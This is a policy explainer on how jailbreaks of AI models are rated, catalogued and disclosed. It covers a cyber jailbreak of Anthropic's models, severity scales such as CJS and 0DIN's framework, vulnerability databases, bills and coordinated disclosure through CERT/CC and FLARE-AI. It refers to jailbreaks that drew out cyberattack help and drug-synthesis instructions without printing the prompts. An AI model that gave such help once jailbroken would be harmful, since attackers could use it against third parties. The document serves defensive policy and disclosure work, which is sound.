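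Although Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. It also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often than before. Researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That judgement covers the safeguards in general, so it doesn't show how serious CAISI thought the Amazon finding was.

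The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No law required Anthropic to get approval before the June release, but one person who spoke to Axios had already called the order "a de-facto licensing regime". Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and a team to monitor its main reporting channels 24 hours a day.

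### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on four measures.

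| Measure | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work, or greatly speeds experts up, and misuse would be severe |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
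| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The assessor scores capability gain first. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, the assessor rates it CJS-0 and stops. Otherwise the assessor scores the other three measures, and the total of all four scores gives a provisional level.

The assessor may then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it if the model has revealed a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another. AISI's automated attack on classifiers might meet the second condition, since developers cannot patch it as a single flaw.

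Two of the measures sound similar but concern different skills. Capability gain measures whether the output helps people who already know how to break into computers. Ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models someone needs to get that output. A jailbreak that produces excellent exploits, but only when a specialist prompts the model, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

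The quality of the output affects capability gain too. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 50 possible vulnerabilities in a program, but only two are real. A novice cannot tell which two, so they still need an expert to check the list. A list of three with two real ones should score higher.

The researcher's jailbreak would score well on breadth because it helps with many kinds of attack. It would score lower on ease of weaponisation because it works only one time in five. She has told only the developer, so it would score zero for discoverability, but if a stranger posted the same jailbreak on X the following week, that score would rise to the maximum. Counting discoverability makes sense for deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak. It would be a bad way to set her payment, because her jailbreak would be rated less severe if she kept it quiet than if she published it.

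Adding the scores also means that very different jailbreaks can get the same total. A jailbreak that gets the maximum of 4 for capability gain and nothing for anything else ties with one that gets four points spread across the measures. The first might give one well-resourced group a devastating attack, while the second might be a widely shared trick of modest use. Assessors have the power to raise a level, which is meant for cases like the first, but they don't have to use it.

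### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a widely used logging library. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model at different times to find the vulnerability.

In the first two versions of the example, the model finds Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool can. The jailbreak gives an attacker a capability he could not get elsewhere, so it is rated as serious. In the last version, a present-day model finds the same vulnerability, but every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0.

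A CJS level is valid only for the date of the assessment, and should carry that date, because it describes how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers already have. A CVSS base score, by contrast, describes the bug itself, so Log4Shell's is still 10, as it was when the bug became public.

This is a sensible way to decide what to repair first. Blocking information that any free scanner provides would do little to stop attackers, and it would annoy people who use the model to protect their own software. But the baseline will keep moving as models improve, and some jailbreaks' severity ratings will drop to zero because other models have started giving the same dangerous help. If five companies' models all help with the same attack, each company can point to the other four and call its own jailbreak informational, even though the attack is easier to carry out than when only one model could help.

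The draft counts "comparable publicly deployed resources" as existing tools, but it is unclear whether that includes a rival's model after someone has jailbroken it. If it does, the industry's most poorly guarded model sets the baseline for everyone. This matters in practice because FAR.AI found that some leading models are far easier to jailbreak than others. A better rule would count what other models do under their normal safeguards, plus anything that open-weight models can do, since nobody can recall them once they are released.

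Measuring capability gain is difficult even with a fixed baseline. Suppose Fable 5 finds a certain vulnerability in 90% of attempts and a weaker model finds it in 5%. Both models can find it, and the weaker one has a 64% chance of doing so within 20 attempts, so for a single target the difference is mostly in the number of attempts needed. But an attacker who checks 1,000 similar programs once each would expect to find about 900 vulnerabilities with Fable 5 and 50 with the weaker model.

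A bug is also easier to find when the tester already knows where it is. Anthropic's account of the Amazon case names the models that identified the same vulnerabilities, but omits the number of attempts and the hints they received. A fair comparison would give each model the same code, instructions and budget, and report how often each succeeded.

Developers knew about the difficulty before Fable 5. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, called the choice of baseline an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) and thought common industry practices might help. In a later report on cyber risks, it added that companies must weigh their models' benefits to defenders, which CJS handles only indirectly.

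### Other scales

CNAS published its own proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. The proposal would rate a jailbreak by universality (how many requests and subjects it works on), depth, unlocks (how dangerous the released material is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce it). Depth, the main addition, distinguishes a jailbreak that gets one answer from one that survives a long conversation or keeps an agent working through an entire attack. AISI's progress with Fable 5 would clearly affect the depth rating.

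CNAS also proposes taking the grading away from developers. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each jailbreak, try variants, test it on other companies' models and then judge its severity. The response would depend on that severity, ranging from a patch for a mild jailbreak, to identity checks on users, to cutting off public access for the worst. In June the government went almost directly to the strongest of these measures while the severity was still in dispute.

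The security company 0DIN uses its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF) to rank the hundreds of submissions its bug bounty receives each month, according to its *JEF Framework Expansion*. One of the framework's main measures is the number of models and vendors that a jailbreak affects, as described in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*. A technique that works on ten models is considered far more dangerous than one that works on a single model.

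By contrast, a CJS score can fall to zero if other models provide the same help. 0DIN rates a technique by how many defences it defeats, while Anthropic rates the consequences of a failure in one model. A developer deciding what to repair immediately needs Anthropic's rating, but anyone deciding which other companies to warn needs 0DIN's.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The newsletter Resilient Cyber says the system is at version 0.8 and covers poisoned data, manipulated models and misbehaving agents as well as jailbreaks, with agents as the first priority. The newsletter's author, a founding member of the project, thinks OWASP would be the most natural organization to host a jailbreak scale. Microsoft also has a severity table for AI flaws, for its own use.

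In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum also proposed a rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS and says it grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to three of Anthropic's four measures. The Forum's scale was written by the companies whose models it will rate, but it could give the largest developers a common vocabulary, since the Forum's members include OpenAI, which Anthropic did not name among the partners on its draft.

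Resilient Cyber warns that separate scales could leave security staff translating between them, as they had to before CVSS became common. It also points out that a score for the jailbreak alone leaves out where the model is running. A jailbroken customer service chatbot can do much less damage than a jailbroken agent with access to a company's live systems. Where the model is running matters a great deal when an agent is hijacked, because the agent's permissions determine what an attacker can steal or break, but it matters less when a criminal only wants advice, which he can use anywhere.

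### Harms outside cybersecurity

CJS covers only cyber misuse, and parts of it would work poorly for biology. A tester can run an exploit on a spare computer and see within minutes whether it works, but might need weeks in a laboratory to check whether a model's answers help someone make a pathogen. Some of the experiments would be too dangerous to attempt. The baseline is also harder to establish, because much of what a biologist knows comes from practice and isn't in any scanner or manual.

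Giving narrow jailbreaks a lower severity rating also looks wrong for biology. In cybersecurity, a technique that works on one vulnerability is less useful than one that works on thousands. But one complete set of instructions for a dangerous pathogen could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The assessor could raise the level for such an output, but a scale designed for biology should assign the higher level by default. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support CJS and want developers to write similar scales for other catastrophic risks, drawing on existing standards such as BioTIER for biology.

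No scale built around attackers would give the surgery's wrong painkiller limit a useful score. The error's severity depends on how many patients see it, how many believe it and how badly an overdose would hurt them. A doctor or pharmacist could estimate that better than a security engineer.

### Who does the grading

The developer usually decides how serious a jailbreak of its own model is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers often use a rubric the researcher has never seen, and that a finding one company treats as top severity might barely interest another. They also think developers have a reason to understate the severity of jailbreaks, because companies like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, and each serious jailbreak they acknowledge weakens that claim.

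CJS reduces the first problem by making a rubric public, but it does less about the second. The rule against lowering a level stops a manager from overriding the total, but the developer still chooses the scores that go into it. The developer can most easily favor itself on capability gain, because a zero there ends the assessment regardless of the other measures. Based on Anthropic's description of the Amazon finding, the capability gain score would presumably have been zero or close to it, and Anthropic ran the tests behind that description.

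Developers do have advantages as graders because they can see their own logs, know how the safeguards work, and can reproduce a jailbreak without sending dangerous material to anyone else. Software vendors often score their own bugs too, but a customer who doubts Larch's score can run the vulnerable version and check. An outsider can't rerun a jailbreak on a hosted model once the developer has blocked it.

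As a remedy, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a published rubric, detailed enough for a specialist in the subject to apply without the company's help. A researcher who disagreed with the grade given to her report could appeal to an independent expert. The company could override the expert only if its leadership signed off. Each override would appear in published statistics, so outsiders could see if a company did this repeatedly. In the longer term, they want a third-party body to do the grading.

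If a company reported three overrides, readers would also need to know how many appeals there were and which levels were in dispute to interpret that number, since moving a jailbreak from CJS-4 to CJS-1 is much worse than moving it from CJS-2 to CJS-1. The expert would need to see the harmful outputs and the comparison with other models, under a confidentiality agreement that did not let the company suppress the grade.

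If a government graded jailbreaks, its standard might still be secret. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework in August for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but is not releasing it publicly. If officials judged the next jailbreak by a secret standard, the developer would again have trouble predicting what would get its model shut down, and researchers could not check whether the decision followed the rules. Officials who had already ordered a shutdown would also have a reason to rate the jailbreak as serious.

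*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a public alternative in which US agencies would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, and publish them within six months. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check compliance, as they do at large banks. The levels would apply to models, so someone would still have to grade individual jailbreaks. But an examiner with access to the developer's systems would be well placed to hear a researcher's appeal.

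In the meantime, outside testing can partly check a developer's severity ratings. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the cost of breaking a model. These estimates don't grade particular jailbreaks, but if a developer rated every report as low severity while outsiders kept breaking its model for $100, its ratings would be hard to believe.

These checks would be too slow for a case like Fable 5 unless someone had prepared the comparison tests beforehand. The models went offline within hours of Amazon's report, according to the Miami Herald, and an appeal could easily take weeks. Developers and CAISI could agree in advance on a set of comparison models, a standard budget for each test and a deadline of a day or two for a first result. The government could still act sooner in an emergency, but it would then have a fixed date for reconsidering.

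## Is there a public database of language-model vulnerabilities?

Several public catalogues cover failures of AI systems, and the largest has almost 20,000 entries, but none is a reliable way to check whether a model still has a particular flaw. The contractor who built the surgery's chatbot therefore can't rely on them to find out which flaws remain in each model he is considering for the next version. If he were choosing a file server, he could look up Larch's product on the CVE List and see which versions had which bugs.

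### The main catalogues

AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, is run by a US non-profit and is the closest equivalent to a CVE List for AI. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* counts biased data and other unintentional failures as AI vulnerabilities, along with weaknesses that attackers exploit. Two other catalogues record events rather than vulnerabilities. The AI Incident Database collects cases in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did, and the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds such cases in the news.

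The rest mainly cover attacks and test results. 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty for AI models, publishes some of the jailbreaks it buys. LVE (Language Model Vulnerability and Exposure) is an open-source project whose name is modelled on CVE. Promptfoo's *Language Model Security Database* summarises research papers.

| Catalogue | What one entry records | Who adds entries | Who checks them | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
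| AVID | A failure of a model or AI product, with evidence | Outsiders, and AVID's own import tools | Many entries repeat other groups' results | Releases promised every week or two |
| AI Incident Database | An event with actual or near harm | Anyone with a published source | Editors, who don't rule on every claim | New editing rules in October 2026 |
| OECD monitor | An incident or hazard in the news | Software | Nobody verifies the articles independently | Daily |
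| 0DIN | An attack on a widely used model or application | Researchers, for up to $15,000 each | 0DIN, usually within two weeks | New terms in October 2026 |
| LVE | A prompt, a model, its settings and an automatic check | Anyone, through the project's code repository | Other contributors | Few contributions |
| Promptfoo | A finding from a paper | Promptfoo | A person approves each entry | 26 more entries between 21 July and 9 September 2026 |

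The AI Incident Database keeps its evidence separate from its own accounts of events. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A wrong answer that nobody relied on usually doesn't qualify. If the patient was about to take the double dose when the daughter stepped in, the painkiller error would probably count as near harm, because someone outside the system prevented the injury. The database accepts only publicly documented cases, so somebody would first have to publish an account of the error. The entry would name the product or model if the editors knew it, but the standard fields don't include a version. Editors can later attach a response, such as an investigation or a correction.

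The OECD monitor is much larger because it uses software to read the news. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how language models sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day into incidents, hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so a later article is likely to appear as a separate event. If a developer took five weeks to fix a chatbot, as Larch did with its server, news of the repair would probably not be added to the original entry. OECD listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards at the start of December 2026. One of the newest had little to do with a flaw in any particular model and instead covered warnings that advanced AI might cause a global collapse in asset values.

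MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue with the 53-field reporting form, is organised by type of attack. The contractor could use its case studies to learn how people attack AI systems, but ATLAS isn't meant to list each model's known weaknesses.

LVE has the best design of the group. According to Starlog's *LVE*, each entry includes a checker, a small program that tests whether an answer shows the flaw, so anyone can rerun the entry on a newer model. Nothing reruns the entries automatically, and coverage is patchy because few people contribute. Checkers are also hard to write. One that looks for keywords is easy to fool, while one that uses another model to judge the answer costs more and may be biased.

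Promptfoo's database had 985 entries covering 1,119 models by 9 September 2026. Its measurements come from research papers, and nobody has verified them independently unless an entry states otherwise. Some entries aren't about attacks. One concerns models that refuse harmless requests, and another describes a benchmark for removing personal details from images of documents.

### Numbers for evidence, but not for flaws

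AVID originally had two kinds of entry. A vulnerability was a general way that AI fails, comparable to a CVE entry, and a report documented one example of it. AVID began with 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar announced a rebuilt version with 277 new reports. He wrote that AVID would add no new vulnerabilities for now because the field hasn't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is.

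That is a fair reason, but it leaves AVID without the part that would have done CVE's job, because AVID numbers each piece of evidence but not the flaw behind it. For example, someone ran the same ready-made attack from garak, an open-source scanner, on Kimi K2 and on a model from Essential AI, and AVID numbered the results separately, as reports 131 and 645 of 2026. If two products shared a faulty piece of code, the CVE Program would give the flaw one number. 0DIN's identifiers are closer to CVE's, since each refers to an attack and can cover many models, but 0DIN numbers only what researchers submit to it.

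Much of AVID also repeats other lists. The first 58 reports of 2026 in AVID's *Database* are copies of CVE records, including one for a WordPress plugin that writes text for search engines. The next 66 describe jailbreaks and prompt injections, and long runs of scanner results follow. Having these in one place is useful, but the contractor would have to separate ordinary software bugs from failures of the models he is considering.

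Even if everyone agreed on a definition, AI would still lack some of what makes CVE records useful. Cattell and colleagues point out that a full entry in the US National Vulnerability Database has a weakness type, a severity score and a standard product name. The names come from a scheme called Common Platform Enumeration, which lets a company quickly check whether a new vulnerability affects its software. Models have no common naming scheme, and a developer can change what a model's name refers to without telling anyone.

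Cattell and colleagues proposed a separate list for model flaws, called Common Flaws and Exposures. They note that the CVE List started in 1999, several years before the schemes for product names, weakness types and severity scores were formally established. A list of model flaws could therefore start before all its supporting standards exist, as long as someone decides which flaws get a number.

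### One jailbreak and nineteen models

AVID (2026) lists a jailbreak that gets models to give instructions for making methamphetamine. The entry, AVID-2026-R0067, is dated 19 February 2026 and includes 0DIN's scores for 19 models. The scores range from 50 to 95, with Alibaba's Qwen Max the highest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 all scored 91.

If the contractor still uses GPT-4.1, he could easily mistake the score of 91 for the percentage of attempts that succeed. *Automating Novel Prompt Injection Discovery for Mozilla's 0din* (joe-b-security, 2026) explains that 0DIN's scoring framework checks whether a model's response contains specific harmful content. A score of 91 means that a response contained most of that content. A jailbreak that produced such a response once in 50 attempts could get the same score as one that produced it every time.

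The entry doesn't give the number of attempts, but each model may have been scored on a single response. All 19 scores are multiples of 1/22, rounded to a whole percentage, which would fit one response marked against a 22-point checklist. Averages over several responses would usually fall between those values. If this guess is right, the gap between GPT-4.1's 91 and GPT-4o's 64 could be largely luck, and the contractor would be wrong to treat GPT-4o as safer.

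He also can't tell whether OpenAI knows about the jailbreak or has blocked it, or whether the test used the same interface and filters as his chatbot. The entry is more useful to an attacker, because it explains the disguise clearly enough to try.

The contractor lacks the kind of version information that GCVE lists for a GitLab prompt injection flaw from October 2026. The flaw first appeared in version 19.1, and GitLab fixed it in 19.2.8 for the 19.1 and 19.2 releases, in 19.3.5 for 19.3, and in 19.4.2 for 19.4. An administrator running 19.3.4 can therefore tell that her system is affected and that updating to 19.3.5 will fix it.

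AVID's scanner reports are better on sample size. For Essential AI's model, AVID gives results for 127 responses and names Together AI as the company that ran the model. One of the two automatic detectors counted all 127 responses as failures, while the other counted 82, or 65%. The entry doesn't explain why they differ.

### What a useful record would contain

The next table compares those two entries with an invented record for the researcher's cyberattack jailbreak. The temperature setting controls how random a model's choice of words is.

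| Field | Jailbreak report | Scanner report | Invented record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate and trials | A content score | 127 responses, two failure rates | 40 successes in 200 attempts |
| How someone judged success | 0DIN's test for one drug | Two detectors, unexplained | A published checker, with 50 responses reviewed by an expert |
| Model snapshot | Name only | Name only | The developer's dated release, or a digital fingerprint of the weights |
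| Access route | Missing | Together AI | The developer's programming interface, with its normal filters |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7 | Missing | Temperature 1.0, no system prompt |
| Test date | Reporting date only | Reporting date only | 3 August 2026 |
| Severity | "Significant Risk" | Missing | CJS-2, assessed on 10 August |
| Developer's response | Missing | Missing | Confirmed on 10 August, classifier retrained on 14 August |
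| Last retest | Missing | Missing | 1 December: no successes in 300 attempts, 6 in 200 with new wording |

The number of trials helps readers judge how much to trust the success rate. With 40 successes in 200 attempts, the true rate is probably between 15% and 26%. The retest shows that the original jailbreak now works less than about 1% of the time, while reworded versions still work about 3% of the time. A record that listed the flaw only as "fixed" would omit these remaining successes.

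Some fields have to be optional. The daughter can't know the model's snapshot or temperature, so she couldn't submit a form that required them. She could give the question, the answer, the date and the surgery's name, and the contractor could add the rest from his logs.

The retest date is the hardest field to maintain, because a developer can change a hosted model at any time. Running each of 1,000 jailbreaks 100 times a month on 20 models would take two million attempts. At one cent each, they would cost $20,000 a month, plus the cost of judging the answers. A volunteer project couldn't afford this, but a government agency or a group of large developers easily could. Retesting only the 100 most serious jailbreaks would cost about $2,000 a month. Whichever organization ran the tests would also need the developers to exempt its accounts from bans.

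### Plans for an official database

In 2024, members of the US Congress introduced two bills that would have extended the official system for listing software flaws to AI. One was Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act. The other, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have required NIST to update the National Vulnerability Database for AI and to study the need for voluntary incident reports. Congress Docket's *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* records that the House Science Committee approved it on 25 September 2024, five days after its introduction. It went no further, and both bills lapsed when the Congress ended, which BABL AI (2024) dates to January 2025.

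The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) succeeds Warner's bill and again aims to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents. The House bill became part of a larger package, the American Leadership in AI Act, according to the office of Rep. Deborah Ross, who originally sponsored the House bill.

On 18 June 2026 Ross and two colleagues introduced a more ambitious bill in the U.S. House, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026). It would have NIST set up a voluntary programme for reporting and tracking AI flaws. Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 9333* says the bill counts failures, accidents and misuse as flaws, even when nobody meant any harm, so the surgery's wrong painkiller limit could qualify. According to PolicyRisk, NIST could build a national, machine-readable database or modify an existing one, and would report to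 Congress within three years. PolicyRisk lists no roll-call votes on the bill.

Two days later, the House Science Committee (2026) prepared a substitute text that starts with definitions. NIST would bring together companies, researchers and others to consider what words such as "vulnerability", "failure mode" and "accident" mean for AI. The problem of defining these terms stopped AVID from publishing new vulnerabilities, and a federal agency is better placed to settle it than a small non-profit. Definitions would still take time, and a voluntary programme can't make developers contribute.

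Representative Moran introduced a different bill in the U.S. House, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which would require certain developers to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. According to PolicyRisk, the deadline would normally be seven days after the developer learns of the incident. The government would get better information, but the contractor would benefit only if the government published some of it.

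The European Union's AI Act also requires some incidents to be reported to the authorities. McGregor writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that the Act and California's SB 53 cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases, and that nobody has yet built the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute such data at scale. A jailbreak that hasn't yet led to harm could easily fall outside rules written for incidents.

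### Why developers hold back

McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database and took part in the DEF CON trial, expected companies and governments to build their own databases and share the contents, as the aviation industry does with accidents, so that each company could learn from the others' failures. Eight years later, this has mostly not happened. He blames the fear of liability, since a written record of harm can become evidence in court. That fear may also explain why some developers don't answer jailbreak reports. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending, and McGregor thinks AI companies will conclude that keeping records of harm is a legal risk.

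He advises governments to start with security incidents, because officials and companies are used to sharing those. This is probably the quickest way to get a working database, but it would leave out the painkiller error and most of the bias and misinformation that dominated the public incident records in Piao and colleagues' study. A government that took his advice would need to set a date for widening the scope, or the database could stay limited to security incidents.

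Developers can benefit from a shared record. A developer that learns of a jailbreak on a competitor's model can test its own. Customers would benefit too, and their questions could pressure developers to fix flaws sooner, as public disclosure has pushed software vendors to release patches sooner.

But customers would have to be careful about judging models by their number of entries. At least 51 consecutive AVID reports concern Kimi K2, because someone ran a long series of scanner tests on it. A model that nobody has scanned would look far safer. A fairer comparison would ignore the totals and use results from the same test on different models.

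Grouping the entries by attack would largely answer NVIDIA's objection that a record for one model repeats what is true of all models. Each jailbreak would have one entry, with a separate line for every model and test date, so differences between models would be easy to see. AVID's report on 19 models already uses this layout, but it needs better measurements.

### Keeping the entries from attackers

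A public list of working jailbreaks would help people who want to misuse models. Larch's advisory could help attackers too, but only against surgeries that hadn't installed the patch. A jailbreak with no complete fix might remain useful for years, especially against open-weight models.

0DIN already uses delay, redaction and different levels of access to limit this risk. It gives vendors up to 120 days to deal with flaws in applications before it publishes them. It has no deadline for flaws in models, and publishes them once it decides that they no longer materially affect mainstream models. For example, it published one jailbreak on 20 July 2026, seven months after the disclosure date of 18 December 2025. The record lists 21 affected models and summarises the technique, but only paying customers can see the full prompts.

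Delaying publication of the prompts is sensible, but 0DIN delayed the whole record, so people using any of those 21 models had no public entry to look up for seven months. The delay also leaves 0DIN to judge when a flaw has stopped mattering, and readers can't tell from the public record whether the developers repaired their models or people moved on to newer ones. A database could publish the affected models, the success rates and the developers' responses after 60 or 90 days, and withhold the method for as long as it remains dangerous.

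Removing the prompt from a public entry may not be enough, because a skilled attacker may need only a one-sentence summary of how the jailbreak disguises a request. Both 0DIN and AVID publish such summaries. For a dangerous jailbreak, the public entry could give only a broad category and the effect. Other catalogues that copied the entry would also have to copy later corrections, or an older, more revealing version might stay online.

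Selling access to a database is a convenient way to fund it but a poor way to decide whom to trust. 0DIN offers a free scanner with 179 tests, while its hosted product has more than 400. A small contractor may have to settle for the free scanner, while a criminal group with a respectable-looking company might be able to buy the hosted product. Access to full prompts should depend on who someone is and why they need them. Affected developers, coordination centres such as CERT/CC, and researchers vetted by an independent body all have a good case for access.

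Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be a target for attackers, and their own reporting tool avoids this risk by not storing reports centrally. A database that reruns its tests can't do the same, because it needs the prompts. It would probably be safest to keep the prompts with a body such as AISI or CAISI, which already handles dangerous test material, and send only the results to the public database.

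Most of these precautions would be pointless for the surgery's chatbot. Its entry could include the patient's question without personal details, the wrong answer, and how many times the contractor got the same answer when he tried it himself.

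## Who tells the other developers and the authorities?

Suppose the researcher's jailbreak for cyberattacks also works on chatbots from four other companies. She has reported it to one developer, which competes with the other four and has no general duty to warn them. If she joined a private bounty programme, its non-disclosure agreement may stop her from warning them herself. Even if the first developer fixes its chatbot, an attacker who finds the same jailbreak can use it on any of the others that remain vulnerable.

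### Many vendors, one case

When Larch's bug turned out to be in a shared library, CERT/CC contacted the other companies that used the library. It handles such cases in VINCE, an online system that gives each case a private workspace. The finder and the vendors can talk there, and each vendor states whether its product is affected. CERT/CC then publishes a vulnerability note with the vendors' statements.

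Longpre and colleagues point to Vultron, a protocol that Householder, then at CERT/CC, designed in 2022 to describe these cases formally. It tracks three yes-or-no facts about each vendor: whether it knows about the bug, whether it has a fix, and whether users have installed the fix. It also tracks three about the whole case: whether the public knows, whether attack code is public, and whether attackers are using the bug. A case with eight vendors therefore has 27 facts to keep up to date, and if one vendor publishes early, the other seven lose their embargo.

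Vultron would need some adjustment for jailbreaks, because repairs are often only partial. The coordinator would have to define how complete a repair must be to count as a fix before it could say when the embargo should end.

### What CERT/CC has done with jailbreaks

The Software Engineering Institute decided in the summer of 2023 that AI needed its own response team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. The team, AISIRT, works alongside CERT/CC.

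CERT/CC has called a jailbreak a vulnerability. Its *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability* (2025), published in January, described a jailbreak that could get ChatGPT to provide illicit or dangerous content. Three months later, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covered two jailbreaks that each worked on products from several companies. CyberMaterial counted eight affected services for one, including ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, and seven for the other. The CERT/CC record includes a statement from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that it would continue to improve its model's protections.

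The April note gave the two jailbreaks a public reference number, VU#667211, so people could discuss them without first settling whether a jailbreak deserves a CVE number. It was less useful as a record of repairs, because customers can't tell from DeepSeek's promise of general improvement whether either jailbreak still works. The note also outlined how the jailbreaks worked, and news sites repeated the outline. Publishing such an outline would be a serious mistake if the jailbreak helped people make weapons.

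*Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that attempts to adapt existing disclosure processes to AI are "doomed to fail", partly because nobody has settled who owns a vulnerability in an AI system. The April note illustrates this problem. The library's maintainers could fix Larch's bug for everyone who used their code, but the eight chatbots have no common maintainer, so each developer has to make its own fix.

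"Doomed" still seems too strong. The other developers mainly need a warning and a few examples, since Peng and colleagues showed that one example can be enough to train a classifier against a whole family of jailbreaks. A coordinator can supply both without deciding who is responsible for the flaw.

### The Disclosure Coordination Center

In March 2025, Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a coordinator designed for AI in the paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. In their summary of the paper, Longpre and Appel call a flaw "transferable" when it is likely to appear in several similar systems.

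Their plan starts with a standard flaw report. The reporter names the system, gives the relevant times, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies it violates. Tags help the recipient decide what to repair first. If the flaw concerns a model's outputs, the reporter should also state how often relevant prompts produce the bad output.

The reports would go to a new body, the Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each one to everyone who might need to act. Besides the model's developer, that could include whoever supplied its training data, the sites that host copies of it, the companies that build products on it, and government agencies. The Center would decide how long to keep sensitive flaws under embargo, handle requests for extensions, and eventually tell the public about the flaws.

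That list of recipients would be hard to build because, as Longpre and Appel acknowledge, companies often put someone else's model into a product without saying so. The Center might know that a flaw affects a certain model but not that the surgery's chatbot runs on it. It would need each model developer either to provide a confidential register of customers or to promise to pass warnings on.

Longpre said in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) that people either email a flaw to the developer and never hear of it again, or shame the company on social media. The team was then talking to partners about a pilot of the Center. It has since built a tool for writing and sending the reports, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for an institution of this kind in August 2026.

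### FLARE-AI, step by step

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is a free, open-source website. Reporting one security flaw to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and CERT/CC through their own forms requires filling in at least 30 fields, based on Longpre and colleagues' counts. FLARE-AI has six required fields, and one report can go to all four organizations.

It starts with three yes-or-no questions. One asks whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, which the site doesn't accept. The other two ask whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it with bad intent. The answers determine the type of report:

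| Has it caused harm? | Could someone misuse it? | Type of report | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Vulnerability | The researcher's jailbreak, before anyone misuses it |
| Yes | Yes | Security incident | A criminal uses the jailbreak to attack a hospital |
| No | No | Hazard | The wrong painkiller limit, caught in time |
| Yes | No | Real-world incident | A patient takes the double dose |

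The six required fields are the reporter's identifier, the system, the flaw's classification, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. Contact details are optional. The rest of the form, up to 30 fields in all, depends on earlier answers. The daughter would not see questions about an attacker's resources, because nobody attacked the surgery's chatbot. The researcher would see them, and could add the steps to reproduce her jailbreak, its success rate, and a session identifier that lets the developer find her conversation in its logs. Once she names a product, the site shows her the policies the flaw may violate.

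FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a file that software can read. One version uses JSON, a common format that labels each piece of information. The other uses JSON-LD, which also records how the pieces are related, such as which company a model belongs to. The recipient's software can sort the report without anyone retyping it, and FLARE-AI can convert the report to the formats that CERT/CC, the CVE Program and AVID use.

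The reporter can download the file without sending it to anyone. If she wants FLARE-AI to send it, the site suggests recipients based on the models she named, and she chooses from dozens of developers, agencies, coordinators and databases. The system is designed to give developers the full technical details and to give public incident databases only the information that can be public.

FLARE-AI keeps no central copy of the reports, so it can't recognise duplicates. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports, with small changes to the prompts, could flood the system, and each recipient would have to sort them out alone. The site also can't show how long a developer took to fix a flaw, because it has no record of the report.

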